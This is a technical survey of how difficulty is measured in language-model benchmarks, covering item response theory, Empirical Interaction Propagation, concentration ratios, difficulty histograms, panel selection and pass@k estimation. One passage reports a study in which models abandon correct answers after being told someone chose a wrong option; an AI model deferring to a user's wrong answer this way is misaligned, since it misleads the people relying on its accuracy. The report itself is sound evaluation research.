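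Some evaluators leave results out on purpose. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a two-parameter model to 102 language models and then chose items for each new model according to its estimated ability. They picked the items with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer narrows down the estimate of ability:

a²P(1 − P)

For a given discrimination, this is highest for items that the model solves half the time. Weak models therefore get easier items than strong models, so their raw percentages can't be compared directly. With ten items per benchmark, this method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that gives every model the same ten representative items.

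When items vary in discrimination, their totals can also rank them differently from their fitted difficulties. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. Models with an ability of 1 solve the first item 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. Models with an ability of −1 solve them 12% and 38% of the time. The items have the same fitted b, but a strong panel fails the second more often and a weak panel fails the first more often. Neither order is wrong, but an evaluator who wants to know how often a particular panel fails should use its average failure rate, since b is only the ability at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

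Discrimination also affects the models' scores. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu found this pattern in MMLU's questions on government and politics. Models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch, with different estimated abilities from other models with similar average results. The branches almost merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination, but they explain that this follows from how the program estimates ability and is not evidence that the model families behave alike.

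When an item's discrimination is close to zero, its difficulty b stops being meaningful. If strong and weak models solve an item equally often, no level of ability marks the point where success becomes likely. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, 3,697 of the 14,042 items (26%) had an estimated discrimination of zero and therefore no defined difficulty. The same was true of 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items. When discrimination is just above zero, small errors in estimating it produce large errors in b. The failure rate is still well defined for all these items, and it is the only difficulty score available for those with zero discrimination.

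Adding a guessing floor makes the difficulty estimate depend on which models failed, as critics of averages want. In the earlier example, if items A and B each have four options, the guessing floor c is 25%. With the same abilities of 1 and −1, item A, which only the strong model solved, gets a difficulty of about 0.3. For item B, which only the weak model solved, the best-fitting difficulty has no upper limit, because the formula treats the weak model's success as a lucky guess and the strong model's failure as evidence that the item is hard. Two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. Small panels also rarely contain enough weak models to estimate c separately for each item, so an evaluator can set it to one divided by the number of options.

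The floor also matters when a benchmark mixes question formats, because random guessing raises success rates on multiple-choice questions but has little effect on open ones. A 30% success rate on a question with four options means that the panel solved it in only about 7% of runs, if the other answers were random guesses.

### More runs or more models

Repeated runs pin down the success rate of each model in the panel. They do much less to show how hard the item is for models outside it. The calculation is the same as for the error of a benchmark score, with models in the place of items. If success rates on an item have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ across all the models that might have been in the panel, the variance of the panel's average failure rate is

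τ²/M + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/(Mk),

with M models and k runs of each. More runs shrink only the second term. For an item with a mean success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard errors are as follows.

| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.6 |
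| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |

Running each of ten models fifty times instead of ten times barely reduces the error, which would still be 9.5 points with unlimited runs. The first term can be ignored only if the evaluator cares about these ten models and no others.

IRT removes part of this error by taking the models' abilities into account. It cannot remove errors specific to one model, such as those caused by a fact the model doesn't know, and running that model again repeats them. Takayama and Shimizu write that repeated queries to a fixed model may reduce noise but do not create additional independent respondents. Different leaderboard entries are not always independent respondents either. Takayama and Shimizu use MMLU data with 6,544 model entries, many of them variants of a few base models, and warn that this number is not a count of independently developed model families.

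Simulations of a two-parameter item response model show how precision depends on the number of models tested. They covered 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 models, with each condition repeated 100 times. The error in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models. The number of runs stayed at five throughout, so the simulations measure the benefit of adding models but do not directly compare it with the benefit of adding runs. The simulated models also followed the formula exactly, with no peculiarities of their own, which makes the errors smaller than they would be in practice.

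### Using the model's own probabilities

For some multiple-choice benchmarks, an evaluator can replace hundreds of runs on a question with one reading of the model's probabilities. If the model has to reply immediately with the letter of an option, the evaluator can often see the probability the model assigns to each letter. When these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the probability of the correct letter is the success rate that a very large number of runs at a temperature of 1 would approach.

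Takayama and Shimizu use these readings in what they call fractional-response IRT. An ordinary fit adds up log P for every correct answer and log(1 − P) for every wrong one. Their version adds

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P),

where q is the probability the model gave to the correct option. If q is exactly 1 or 0, the formula is the ordinary one, so a single fit can combine models that report probabilities with models that only give answers.

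In the researchers' simulations, panels of models with probabilities gave the most precise results. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. When they instead added right-or-wrong models to 100 models with probabilities, the error rose at first because the program gave the noisy answers the same weight as the precise ones. It began to fall as they added more models. The size of these effects depends on how much the simulated probabilities varied between readings, which the researchers set based on earlier measurements.

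For the real MMLU data, the researchers combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project that ran its models at temperature zero. The 22 models that appeared in both sources tended to get higher ability estimates from HELM's answers. Most of the gap in average scores disappeared when the researchers converted each set of probabilities into a single answer by picking the most probable option. This is the same difference as between greedy and sampled scores. A model that gives the correct option a 60% probability scores 0.6 on that question in the leaderboard data and 1 in HELM's. Without the conversion, combining the two sources would treat a difference in procedure as a difference in ability.

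The method does not work for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning, which may differ between runs. For those models, and for programming or agent tasks, repeated runs are still the way to estimate a success rate.

### Letting strong models count for more

Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP), the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, takes the identity of the failing models into account without fitting any curves. It adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Here the links run between models and items, and the method calculates two kinds of scores from each other:

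- A model's competency is the sum, over the items it solved, of each item's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.
- An item's difficulty is the sum, over the models that failed it, of each model's competency divided by the number of items that model failed.

The calculation starts with equal scores and repeats both steps until the scores settle, which took about nine rounds for 30 models and 35,550 questions. At each step it also divides 15% of the total score evenly, which guarantees that the scores converge to a single solution. It leaves out questions that all models solved or all failed, about 2% of the set, and counts them as the easiest or the hardest. The method also accepts fractions in place of right or wrong, so an evaluator can enter success rates from repeated runs.

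A strong model's failure has a large effect in EIP because the model has high competency spread over few failures. On one question that 15 of the 30 models failed, GPT-4o alone accounted for 33% of the difficulty score, while the seven weakest failing models together accounted for 19%. In the earlier example, EIP would rate item B, which only the weak model solved, as the harder of the two. Critics of simple averages want this result, but it is risky when an item's reference answer is wrong, because strong models that agree on the right answer will all be marked as failing and EIP will give their failures the most weight.

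To test the method, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had 20 people, including two of the paper's authors, judge which question in each of 70 pairs was harder. EIP matched the majority view on 90% of the pairs, compared with 62.9% for a simple count of the models that failed each question, 50.0% for the one-parameter model and 51.4% for the two-parameter model.

The gap between the count and the one-parameter model is odd, because on a complete matrix the two must rank the questions identically. With 30 models there are only 29 possible counts for the questions in the analysis, so many questions tie, and the two methods may have broken ties differently. The program that fitted the IRT models may also have stopped too early, since it was limited to 1,000 steps to estimate more than 35,000 parameters. Either way, the comparison probably understates how well a properly fitted IRT model can perform. EIP's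 lead over the simple count is more informative, although part of it may also come from separating questions that have the same count.

EIP took 0.006 seconds and the one-parameter model took half an hour, but a plain average is just as quick as EIP. EIP's question rankings were also stable when the researchers removed 15 of the 30 models at random, correlating at 0.94 with the original rankings.

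With a panel of only large models, 58% of the questions came out as too easy to tell apart, and with only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30% came out as impossible. The mixed panel reduced such extremes to below 3%. Its agreement with the human majority was 90%, compared with 39% to 64% for panels of similarly sized models. Averages and IRT have the same problem. In the one-parameter IRT model, the information a run provides about an item's difficulty is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for a model that succeeds half the time and about 0.01 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. A panel therefore needs models of widely different ability to measure both easy and hard items.

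### Do the scores carry over to other models?

A difficulty score can look more general than it is if the model of interest helped to produce it. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' data, difficulties based on the 26 open models alone correlated at 0.96 with those from the full panel, but the same 26 models were part of that 30-model panel. Difficulties based on the four proprietary models, also part of the panel, correlated with the full panel's at 0.78.

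Leaving out the model of interest avoids this. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They scored each question's difficulty for one model by the share of the other three that answered correctly. This score has only four possible values, but it still predicted how often the left-out model would abandon a correct answer. To test this, they told a model that someone else had chosen a particular wrong option on a question it had answered correctly. The model switched to that option 6.6% of the time on English questions that were easy for the other models, and 27.8% of the time on those that all three others had failed.

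The correctness of individual answers correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models. At these correlations, two models that each answer half the questions correctly are both right or both wrong on 70% to 76% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the difficulty is therefore shared between models, but a large part of the variation is not. Part of that unshared variation is noise, because each model answered each question only once, and averaging repeated runs would raise the correlation. Pooling the languages may have inflated the correlation, because the models answered 62% of the English questions correctly and 48% of the others.

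Difficulty measured on one model carries over to other models better for groups of questions than for single questions. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 25 puzzle tasks in English and Korean, with a program that generates new puzzles. They adjusted the program's settings until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. They then tested 15 other models and set aside three that solved less than 3% of the benchmark. For the remaining 12, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task (85%), or 94% if ties are counted. On four of the tasks, the researchers repeated the adjustment with two other reference models and tested each on the other's puzzles. The difficulty order held in seven of eight cases.

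The level of difficulty varied between models. The reference model averaged 52% over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 averaged 85% and Solar-100B 14%. On one task, a cipher that uses the component letters of Korean syllables, the reference model solved 55% of the puzzles and Qwen3.5-27B solved none, although it solved 35% of the English version. The difficulty order also applies only to sets of 100 puzzles, whose averages hide the differences between individual puzzles. A label such as "hard" can therefore help in choosing questions for a new model, but finding out how difficult they are for that model still requires running it.

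Kordi and colleagues checked their ten difficulty bins in a similar way, with Qwen3 models that had not been included in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

### Model difficulty and human difficulty

Early work on model-based difficulty still used human judgment as the standard. Easy2Hard-Bench (Ding et al., 2024) fitted an IRT model to leaderboard results. Kordi and colleagues report that Ding's team searched for the subset of models whose difficulty ranking best matched the judgments of human annotators. A score built this way will agree with people partly because the researchers chose the models to match them.

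Kordi and colleagues fitted their difficulty scores without using human opinion, then compared the scores with it. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest were 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in MATH (a set of competition problems), and 0.49, between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither pattern held across benchmarks. Difficulty correlated at −0.08 with the number of steps in MATH and at −0.28 with answer length in MMLU-Pro. These measures, along with school grades and expert ratings, are indirect because they describe what should be hard for people. Nobody checked how many people got the questions wrong.

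Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had better data in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They collected more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing examination, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Each question had a difficulty rating based on real test-takers. For the licensing examination, more than 300 medical students answered each question. The researchers compared these ratings with two kinds of evidence from more than 20 models. One was the models' own estimates of how hard each question was for students. These correlated with the true ratings at 0.28 on average, from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Models that were better at solving problems were not reliably better at estimating difficulty. For example, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44.

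Li and colleagues fitted a one-parameter model to the models' own results. The resulting difficulties correlated with the human ratings even more weakly than the stated estimates did, because many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. A weak correlation is also to be expected if most of the panel solves most of the questions, since model difficulty then varies little. A panel with more weak models might agree with students somewhat better.

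These findings don't necessarily contradict EIP's 90% agreement with people, because the studies measured different things. In EIP's experiment, people judged which of two questions looked harder, whereas the examination data record which questions students got wrong. A long calculation can look hard but be easy for a trained student. EIP's result also comes from 70 pairs, each drawn from a single subject, while the correlations are based on rankings of hundreds or thousands of questions. Evaluators who need to know how hard a question is for people have to collect human answers to it.

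## The shapes of difficulty distributions

A histogram of per-item success rates shows how difficult a benchmark's items are for a single model. The horizontal axis is the success rate, and the height of each bar is the share of items at that rate. An average score of 50% can come from two equal bars at 0% and 100% or from a single bar at 50%. Most real histograms fall somewhere between these extremes. If the benchmark is easy for the model, nearly all items are close to 100% and the hard items form a tail. For a much weaker model, most items in the same benchmark can be close to 0%.

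### Measuring how far items pile up at the ends

The concentration ratio puts a number on this:

ρ = σ²/(μ(1 − μ))

The mean success rate over the items is μ, and the variance of those rates is σ². The variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), and it reaches that limit only when the model solves each item either every time or never, so that the histogram has bars only at the two ends. The ratio σ²/(μ(1 − μ)) is 1 in that case, 0 when all items are equally hard, and 1/3 when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution, which Wang found to fit many models well, the ratio is 1/2 at every mean.

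The ratio is also the correlation between the results of two runs on the same item. Two runs on an item with success rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all items, that comes to

2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

Statisticians know the ratio as the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend publishing it next to accuracy.

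Distributions with the same mean and ratio can have different shapes, so a histogram is needed to distinguish them. If half the items have a success rate of 25% and half have 75%, the mean is 50% and the ratio is 0.25. A benchmark with an eighth of its items at 0%, an eighth at 100% and the rest at 50% has the same mean and ratio, but it includes items that the model never solves.

### Do models answer reasoning questions at random?

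Zhang and colleagues drew histograms from their 50 runs per item and concluded that models "resemble random samplers" on prompts that need strong reasoning. They based this on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MuSR, where many items had intermediate success rates. On GSM8K, which they consider simpler, success rates were closer to 0 or 1.

The ratio gives a way to test this reading. Zhang and colleagues do not report it, but it follows from their standard errors (SE). Solving the variance formula for σ², with n items and k runs, gives

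σ² = (n·SE² − μ(1 − μ)/k)/(1 − 1/k).

For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, the mean is 63.4% and the standard error 0.40 points over 12,187 items. That makes σ² about 0.194 and μ(1 − μ) about 0.232, so the ratio is 0.84. The same calculation for all sixteen combinations gives:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
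| GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| IFEval | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| MuSR | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Rounding in the published errors can change these values by about 0.02. The values are also up to 0.02 too high, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the errors from the raw spread of estimated rates, which includes some random variation between runs.

A true random sampler would have the same success rate on every item, like a student guessing among four options, and its ratio would be 0. The three smaller models come closest to this on MuSR. Two runs of Ministral disagree on 38% of the MuSR items, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Random sampling does not describe the results on MMLU-Pro, where two runs of Llama 70B disagree on fewer than 8% of the items. They would disagree on 46% if all items were equally hard for the model.

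IFEval also has a higher ratio than GSM8K for all four models, whereas the "random sampler" reading implies a lower one. The GSM8K histograms look more compact mainly because the models solve 85% to 95% of the items, so few items can have intermediate success rates. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 on GSM8K and MuSR, the success rates of Llama 8B spread further into the middle, while those of Llama 70B changed less.

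Newer results for agents fall in a similar range. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools. Across all the models in the study, the ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents.

The lowest ratio was GPT-4o's on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly there, with a ratio of 0.63. By the formula above, two runs of GPT-4o disagree on about 9% of those questions and two runs of GPT-5 on about 18%. GPT-4o is more predictable because it nearly always fails, although Mustahsan and colleagues read GPT-5's higher ratio as greater consistency. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the mean. This level also has only 26 questions.

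### One model's histogram and a panel's

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides a clear example of a histogram for one model. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options, without the questions, for 11,990 items from a Ukrainian examination for judges. The model made eight attempts at each item, with the options in random order. It picked the right option 38.3% of the time overall, but it was wrong on all eight attempts for 29.3% of the items and right on all eight for 11.8%. If it had a 38.3% chance on every item, those shares would be about 2% and 0.05%, so some sets of options evidently give the answer away while others mislead.

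The horizontal axis of a panel histogram is usually the number of models that solved an item, often with one run each. Averaging over models moves items towards the middle because models know different facts, so a middle bar can contain items that some models always solve and others never do. For a large panel of equally accurate models, the ratio for the averages approaches the correlation between single answers from different models. Ravikiran and Vohra measured that correlation at 0.40 to 0.52 on multiple-choice questions, so a panel histogram can have many items in the middle even when each model is very consistent across runs.

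Two benchmark papers from September and October 2026 report how many questions every model solved and how many none did. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling from the date and hour of birth. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. In both, every model answered each question once at temperature zero.

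| Benchmark | Items | Models | Solved by all | Mixed | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazi, original | 3,000 | 6 | 53.2% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Bazi, final | 2,492 | 6 | 44.9% | 47.0% | 8.2% |
| Colombian law (multiple choice) | 305 | 15 | 31.1% | 67.2% | 1.6% |

In both sets, far more items were solved by every model or by none than chance would produce. If all items in the final Bazi set were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, 14% of the items would be solved by all six models and only about one item would be solved by none. Under the same assumptions, 1% of the Colombian questions would be expected to be solved by all 15 models.

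Both papers call their distributions bimodal, meaning that they have two peaks. The term fits the Bazi results better than the Colombian ones. Only five of the Colombian questions received no correct answers from any model, and only 27 received three or fewer, so that histogram is mostly one large peak at the easy end with a tail.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, also uses the word loosely. It groups its questions under 118 rules and reports each model's accuracy on each rule. Averaged over 30 models, 18.8% of the rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, and 31.2% were between 40% and 60%. An even spread would put 20% in each band, so the average histogram is higher in the middle than a flat one, although the rules do cluster at one end for the best and worst models.

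The shares in the table are not directly comparable between benchmarks. Adding a model to a panel can only lower the shares of items solved by all models and by none, so a test with 31% of items solved by all 15 models may be easier than one with 45% solved by all six. The shares also depend on how failed replies are scored. Li and Huang counted invalid or empty answers as wrong, and almost 6% of one model's answers were invalid, which kept some items out of the "solved by all" group.

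A histogram can also combine different kinds of questions. All six models solved 58.8% of the Bazi questions about rules, but only 25.3% of those that asked the model to interpret a birth chart. The answer key came from a language model and experts never fully reviewed it, so "solved" means matching that key. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a collection of finance exam questions, contains 188 that none of the 17 models solved, and 141 of those lacked part of the material needed to answer them.

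In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose that difficulties roughly follow a log-normal curve, with many easy items and a long tail of hard ones, and that progress uses up the easy items first. They offer no histogram as evidence. The Colombian results look somewhat like this curve, but the Bazi results have a second cluster at the hard end.

### Comparing 25 benchmarks with an even spread

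Sun and colleagues made the broadest comparison of shapes, covering 25 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agent tasks. For the 21 non-agent benchmarks, they ran 12 open models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They ran each model 32 times per item on four small sets of competition problems, eight times on the other mathematics benchmarks and four times on the rest. For the four agent benchmarks, they took single-run results for 15 to 66 proprietary models from a public leaderboard.

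They fitted a one-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice items, then rescaled the difficulties so the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1. Leaving out any one of the 12 models barely changed the difficulties, which correlated at 0.91 or higher with those from the full set.

Their measure of mismatch compares these difficulties with an even spread. It sorts the n items by difficulty, pairs them with n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and averages the distance between each item and its point. An even spread gives 0, and a benchmark with nearly all its items at the midpoint gives about 0.25. Ten of the 25 benchmarks scored 0.10 or more. The other measure is the largest gap, which is the longest stretch of the scale without an item. This gap was at least 0.10 for eight benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

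| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 541 | 0.159 | 0.046 | 0.189 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
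| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (agents) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

Three theorems explain why these numbers might matter, and one of them concerns comparing two models. If the gap between the models' success rates changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then the gap measured on the benchmark differs from the gap under the desired spread of difficulties by at most L times the distance between the benchmark's spread and the desired one. With L = 0.5 and an even spread as the target, the distortion on MATH-500 is at most 8.2 points, so a true gap larger than that can't be reversed.

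Another theorem supports an even spread of difficulties as the default. Suppose one model beats another by a known average amount over the whole scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. Any uneven weighting underweights some difficulties, and if the advantage lies there, the measured advantage will be smaller than the average. Only an even weighting preserves the full average wherever the advantage lies.

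The theorem on gaps describes when repeated runs can detect progress during training. If a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty that contains no items, its success rate on every item stays the same, so no number of repeated runs can reveal the improvement. If the improved stretch is wider than the largest gap between items, it must contain at least one item, and enough runs will reveal the change.

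This worst case cannot occur under the IRT model that placed the items on the scale, because in the one-parameter formula any rise in ability raises the success rate on all items. Real models depart from the formula, so an improvement could be confined to a gap between two neighbouring difficulties, but a sudden jump there with no change at either difficulty seems unlikely. The result also does not assume the limit L that the theorem on comparing models relies on. With such a limit, a large improvement inside a narrow gap would usually show up at its edges.

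Sun and colleagues also built BenchFill, a method for writing new items to fill the gaps. A language model rewrites existing items of about the right difficulty, and the same 12 models attempt each new version. BenchFill then estimates the version's difficulty, holding the models' abilities fixed. The best versions become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds. Another model checks the answers, and human experts review the items chosen for the benchmark.

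Adding three new items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the total length of its three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. The researchers then extended the AMC 2023 set from 40 to 80 items and three yearly AIME sets from 30 items each to between 50 and 53.

They tested an even spread of difficulty by removing items from eight mathematics benchmarks until each was closer to it. They then ranked the 12 models on each reduced benchmark and compared that ranking with the one from the average of the other seven. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random gave 0.895. Most of the gain came from Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The average gain over the other seven benchmarks was only 0.018.

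### What happens when the scale stretches

Both of these measures depend on the units of difficulty. For example, three items with fitted difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 sit at 0, 0.5 and 1 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The one-parameter formula can be rewritten with e^b as the difficulty instead of b. It predicts the same success rates, but the rescaled items now sit at 0, 0.12 and 1, so the larger gap covers 88% of the scale. Replacing each difficulty with its rank makes the items in any benchmark without ties evenly spaced.

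Fixing the easiest item at 0 and the hardest at 1 makes the distance from the even spread depend on the number of items. If the fitted difficulties follow a bell curve, the expected distance is about 0.09 for 100 items and about 0.13 for 1,000 items from the same curve. The larger sample contains more extreme items, which squeeze the rest into a smaller part of the scale. The threshold of 0.10 would therefore flag only the larger benchmark, although both have the same underlying shape. All ten benchmarks that Sun and colleagues flag have at least 164 items.

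The data also contain the least information about items at the two endpoints, which every model solves or every model fails. The prior largely determines how far out these items lie. For this reason, Manrique and colleagues interpret their own IRT results only qualitatively. Sun and colleagues tried several priors and found highly consistent difficulties, but all of those priors were bell curves on the same scale.

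The theorem favouring an even spread holds for a given scale but doesn't determine which scale to use. "No information about where the advantage lies" means something different on the e^b scale, where an even weighting puts far more weight on the hardest items. The even spread is therefore a convention tied to the IRT scale rather than a neutral standard. It is also not always desirable. A thousand items of similar difficulty can separate models near that level very precisely, which may be what an evaluator wants, while an even spread covers a wider range with less precision at each level.

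Some of the analysis does not depend on how the difficulty scale is stretched. Stretching changes the width of a gap between two neighbouring items, but the gap stays empty. An evaluator with a real target, such as a sample of the tasks that users bring, can place those tasks and the benchmark's items on one scale and compare the share of each that falls below any given difficulty. The largest difference between those shares stays the same when the scale is stretched.

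### Effects of the number of runs

A histogram from few runs is wider than the true one. With k runs per item, the raw ratio of the estimated success rates has an expected value of about

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

The spread of observed solve rates can be measured as their variance divided by the largest variance possible with the same mean. With one run, this ratio is always 1 because every item's observed rate is 0 or 100%. If every item has a true solve rate of 50%, four runs give a ratio of about 0.25, and about an eighth of the items are solved either every time or never. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four runs put about 20% of the items at each of the five possible observed rates, so about 20% are never solved even though none has a true rate of exactly 0.

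With k runs per item and a raw ratio r, the estimate (kr − 1)/(k − 1) removes the excess. Two runs per item are enough if there are many items. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their ratio took 8 to 16 runs to stabilize on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. Part of that drift may come from the formula they give, which uses the raw variance of the item averages.

Placing individual items requires more runs when the ratio is low. The share of the observed variation that reflects real differences between items is

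kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this formula to decide how many runs are needed to compare agent set-ups. The same formula applied to items implies that reaching a share of 80% takes about 13 runs when ρ is 0.24, as it is for Ministral on MuSR. One run is enough for Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro.

Running each question only a few times also leaves gaps in a histogram of success rates. Eight runs can produce only nine success rates. If the bars are ten points wide, the bar from 40% to just under 50% will be empty because none of those rates falls in it. Using one bar for each possible number of successes avoids these gaps.

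The same effect sets a minimum for the largest gap that Sun and colleagues can measure. Twelve models with four runs each make 48 attempts per item, so an item's total can range from 0 to 48 correct answers. In a one-parameter fit without a guessing floor, items with equal totals get the same difficulty, apart from small computational errors. A benchmark of any size therefore has at most 49 difficulty levels, and its largest gap is at least 1/48, or 0.021. The largest gap among IFEval's 541 items is 0.046, so even the best possible spread of totals would leave a gap nearly half as large. Comparing such gaps with those of a continuous even sample, as the paper does, exaggerates the gaps in large benchmarks.

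### Effects of the panel and of item selection

The shape of the histogram depends on which models are in the panel. Strong models solve most items, so a panel of them rates most items as easy. Sun and colleagues included a model with 1.7 billion parameters and an early chat model, Vicuna 7B, in their panel, so items that every current leading model solves can still have intermediate scores. They used a different and much stronger panel for agent benchmarks, so differences in difficulty between, for example, GAIA and AIME partly reflect the difference in panels.

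Deleting questions directly changes the shape of the distribution. After seeing the models' results, Li and Huang removed 508 of their 3,000 Bazi questions, 477 of which all six models had solved. The share of questions solved by all six fell from 53.2% to 44.9%, and each model's score fell by 3.9 to 5.9 points, although no answers had changed. Li and Huang keep the original results as their reference for that reason.

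When an evaluator selects items because a model failed them, the same model will usually do better on them the next time. This is regression to the mean. Some of the failures were bad luck, and luck does not repeat. If the evaluator keeps the items that a model failed on one run, its expected score on a fresh run is

μ(1 − ρ).

When Llama 70B is rerun on the MMLU-Pro questions it got wrong, it answers about 10% of them correctly. For Ministral on MuSR, the figure is 39%. A developer who collects Ministral's failures, trains a new version and retests it on them could therefore see accuracy rise from 0 to 39% without any real improvement.

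A set of questions can also be much harder for the model used to select it than for other models. Ovcharov kept the 8,128 questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5 had picked the right option in at most four of eight attempts without seeing the question. Haiku then scored 20.4% on them, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%. Some of that gap reflects GPT-5.6's greater ability.

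Selecting items by estimated difficulty has a similar effect in BenchFill. On average, the chosen items were within 0.005 of their target difficulty. But the program picked them from many candidates because those same estimates were closest to the target, so new runs would probably put them further away. Evaluators can avoid this problem by selecting items with one set of runs and measuring them with a fresh set.

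## Questions that are never answered correctly, and what more attempts find

With more runs, a model would eventually solve some of the items it has never solved. The number depends on how many of these items have success rates just above zero. That part of the difficulty distribution is hard to measure because all the items in it have the same record of no successes.

### From success rates to pass@k

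For a whole benchmark, pass@k depends on f(p), the density of success rates. This is the smooth curve that a histogram approaches as the number of items grows and the bars get narrower. Averaging each item's chance of k failures, (1 − p)^k, over this curve gives

pass@k = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

The table extends the earlier comparison of benchmarks on which a model scores 50%, adding a Beta distribution and larger numbers of runs.

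| Success rates | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every item | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), with many items near 0 and 1 | 50% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| 0 on half the items, 1 on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the integral becomes a product of k factors:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

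Each factor is the chance that the model fails an item again after failing it on every earlier attempt. With a = b = 0.5, the first ten factors are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on up to 19/20, and their product is 17.6%. The factors get closer to 1 because the model solves the easier items in earlier rounds, which leaves the harder ones.

In practice researchers know only that c of n runs were correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex curve: an estimate of p that is slightly too low raises the failure chance by more than one that is equally too high reduces it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an unbiased formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for programming tests:

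estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n recorded runs are all incorrect. With one success in ten runs, five runs picked at random include the successful one half the time, so the formula gives a pass@5 of 50%, while the simple substitution gives 41%.

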